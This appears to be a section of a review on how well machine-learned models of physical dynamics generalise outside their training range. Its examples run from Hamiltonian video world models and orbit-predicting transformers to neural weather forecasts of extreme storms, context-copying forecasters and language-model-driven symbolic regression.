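Several recent models learn an energy from video and derive the motion from it. *Structured Latent Dynamics for Long-Horizon Embodied World Models* (2026) trained models to predict 10 or 30 frames and then ran them for longer. The energy of the generated motion stayed much closer to the true energy when the model had a Hamiltonian structure. *LeHami* (2026) learns by predicting a compressed description of each frame instead of generating images, and it obtains the momenta as rates of change of the positions. It also runs far beyond the length of its training sequences. Both papers test longer times, where a conserved energy is most useful, as it is in simpler Hamiltonian networks.

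Laird and Clark (2026), in *Unlocking Temporal Generalization in Hamiltonian Video Dynamics Models*, trained a model on videos of a damped mass on a spring, pushed up or down by an outside force. The training frames were 0.4 time units apart, and they tested it on frames up to 1.5 units apart. The rollouts failed at large steps because the learned effect of the push added too much energy. Limiting that effect stopped the energy growth, but the predicted mass then drifted out of step with the real one.

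To find the cause of the drift, they divided each large step into smaller ones without retraining. Splitting a step of 1.5 into four substeps of 0.375, close to the training value, almost eliminated the error. The learned energy was therefore good enough, and the solver caused the drift. Even the exact law would have failed without substeps, because their solver is unstable for this spring at steps above 1.

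### Accurate orbits without a force law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict planetary orbits, using 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system. The predictions were poor. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression to find a formula for the predicted force in terms of the two masses and the distance. Newton's law is $F\propto m_1m_2/r^2$. For five samples of solar systems, the regression returned five different formulas, such as $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When a model received the true masses, positions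 and velocities instead, the same procedure recovered Newton's law each time.

A regression fitted to inaccurate forces will return some odd formula, and a different one for each sample, so the strange formulas add little to the finding that the forces were wrong. In a broader test, Vafa and colleagues trained copies of the transformer on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the true physical state. If the transformer organised orbits by that state, its predictions should have been similar for orbits in similar states, but often they were not. These experiments test whether a model's knowledge transfers to a new task, not how well it predicts orbits outside the training range.

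The model's coarse position data may explain part of the failure. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units, each about 0.014 units wide. From one week to the next, gravity changes Earth's weekly displacement by about one bin width, and Jupiter's by about a twenty-seventh of that. Three successive weekly positions therefore reveal little or nothing about the force, so the model has to combine positions from a long stretch of the orbit, which favours learning the orbit's shape.

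*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identified a related problem. The model starts with an unrelated random code for each bin, so it has to learn from data that neighbouring bins are close together in space. After training, the best linear readout of these codes accounted for only 86% of the variation in position. In smaller experiments, fewer bins and more data improved this internal map, while lengthening the codes helped only up to about eight numbers.

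They then trained transformers on elliptical orbits around a fixed sun, with positions represented as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the inputs during training largely fixed this, because the model learned to recover from them. The remaining question was how much of the past the model could see.

| Information recovered from the model's internal signals | Model sees 2 positions | Model sees 100 positions |
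|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 99.9% of variation | about 90% |
| Size and orientation of the ellipse | about 90% | 99.8% |

With a long history, the model fitted an ellipse and continued it. With only two positions, it represented the force. The reason is visible in the approximate update for a planet at position $r_i$,

$$r_{i+1}\approx 2r_i-r_{i-1}-\Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,r_i}{\|r_i\|^3}.$$

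Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse, so an accurate model has to calculate the last term in some form. Restricting the model to two positions shrinks the hypothesis class, but it does so by supplying the fact from mechanics that position and velocity are enough to determine what happens next.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model based on forces should extrapolate much better, but they did not test this. Within the training range, the long-history models predicted better because they averaged out noise. Outside that range, the force-based model would still need to continue the inverse-square law. The training orbits reached at most 3.6 units from the sun, and nothing in a transformer ensures that the force it learns falls off correctly at 10 units. Building locality into the model helps with the form of the update, but the model must still fit the force to the training data.

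### Storms stronger than any in training

Neural weather models, which learn from decades of reconstructed global weather, provide a test on real data. They now match or beat physics-based models on many standard measures. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a model can forecast storms stronger than those it learned from. They trained versions of FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, and another had no tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale. They tested both on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

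The two versions had about the same average accuracy on global weather, but the version trained without strong storms could not accurately forecast the category 5 storms. It had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions did have some skill at forecasting category 5 storms in that region. The model could apply what it had learned about strong storms elsewhere, even though its inputs reveal the region and what it learned could have been specific to one ocean. This resembles the video models' success with new combinations, because the training data still included strong storms elsewhere and weaker storms in that region.

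Tests on record-breaking weather gave a similar result, though no data had been deliberately removed. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared the neural models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the European weather centre's main physics-based model. For record heat, cold and wind, the physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast lengths. The neural models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and their errors were larger when the record was broken by a wider margin.

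That pattern is consistent with a model whose output flattens or returns towards familiar values outside its training range. It does not show whether excess expressive power is the cause, because the two kinds of model differ in almost every way. The physics-based model calculates air motion from equations that hold for both strong and weak storms, though it also uses approximate formulas for processes such as cloud formation.

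### Forecasting an unfamiliar system from a short recording

Some pretrained models can forecast a system that was not in their training data from a short recording, called the context, without further training. According to Dakhmouche and Gorji, such models do well at short range but have been less accurate than simple linear or seasonal forecasts at long range, even with hundreds of millions of parameters. The comparison they cite uses cloud computing data, which follows no fixed physical law, so it is only indirect evidence about physical dynamics.

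For physical systems, the main question is whether the model infers a law from the context or copies from it. In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) tested a simple baseline that finds the earlier stretch of the recording most similar to the latest one, then repeats what followed. This baseline predicted a wide range of dynamical systems better than leading pretrained forecasters, and they found signs that those forecasters often copy in a similar way.

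Copying can work surprisingly well on a chaotic attractor because the motion keeps returning close to earlier states. With $n$ recorded points on an attractor of dimension $d$, the nearest earlier state is typically at a distance proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. The difference then grows like $e^{\lambda t}$, so the forecast stays accurate for a time of about

$$t\approx\frac{\ln n}{\lambda d}+\text{constant}.$$

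For the Lorenz system, with $\lambda\approx0.9$ and $d\approx2.06$, a context ten times longer extends the forecast by only about 1.2 time units. Copying also cannot produce a state that is absent from the recording. If the recording contains only small pendulum swings, copying will continue them well but cannot predict the motion at 170 degrees.

*True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) introduces DynaMix, a pretrained model for dynamics that combines several small recurrent networks and uses the context to weight them. DynaMix reproduced the long-term behaviour of systems absent from its training data, where general forecasters such as Chronos failed, and it has about 0.1% as many parameters as they do. This fits the view that too many parameters are harmful, but DynaMix also differs in its training data, training method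 and recurrent structure, any of which could explain the result.

More varied training data also seems to help, as it did for falling objects in video. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, trained a transformer on about 20,000 artificial chaotic systems. It could forecast unfamiliar systems, and its accuracy improved with the number of different training systems even when the total amount of data stayed the same.

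Forecasting an unfamiliar system is extrapolation in one sense, because the model has not seen the system's governing law before. But the context normally shows motion on the same attractor that the model has to forecast, so success does not show that the model could find a second attractor or predict motion at an energy the context never reached.

### Language models that write equations

A large model can also propose a formula for making predictions instead of making them itself. Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024) introduced such a method in *LLM-SR*. A language model receives a description of the problem and its variables, then writes a candidate equation as a short program with undetermined constants. An ordinary optimiser fits the constants to the data. The method keeps the best candidates and gives them back to the language model, which proposes improvements.

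The tests covered nonlinear oscillators, bacterial growth and the stretching of a metal, with separate tests inside and outside the training range. The equations had lower errors than those from standard symbolic regression, and the advantage was largest outside the range.

A language model has far more expressive power than any of the networks that failed on the pendulum or the Duffing oscillator, but here it is used only to search for a law. The final prediction comes from a formula with a few constants. The method thus uses a large model to search a small class of laws, much as SINDy-SHRED does.

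A short formula can still be wrong, because noisy recordings of small swings barely distinguish the sine in the pendulum's equation from a cubic. If a language model is told that the data come from a pendulum, it will probably propose the sine because textbooks in its training data describe pendulums. This is a sensible use of knowledge that didn't come from the recording.

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *LLM-SRBench* to reduce the benefit of memorization. Its 239 problems include familiar laws in unusual forms and equations with invented terms. With the language models of early 2025, the best method found the correct form in 31.5% of cases. A formula with the wrong form has the same weakness as one built from a library with a missing term.
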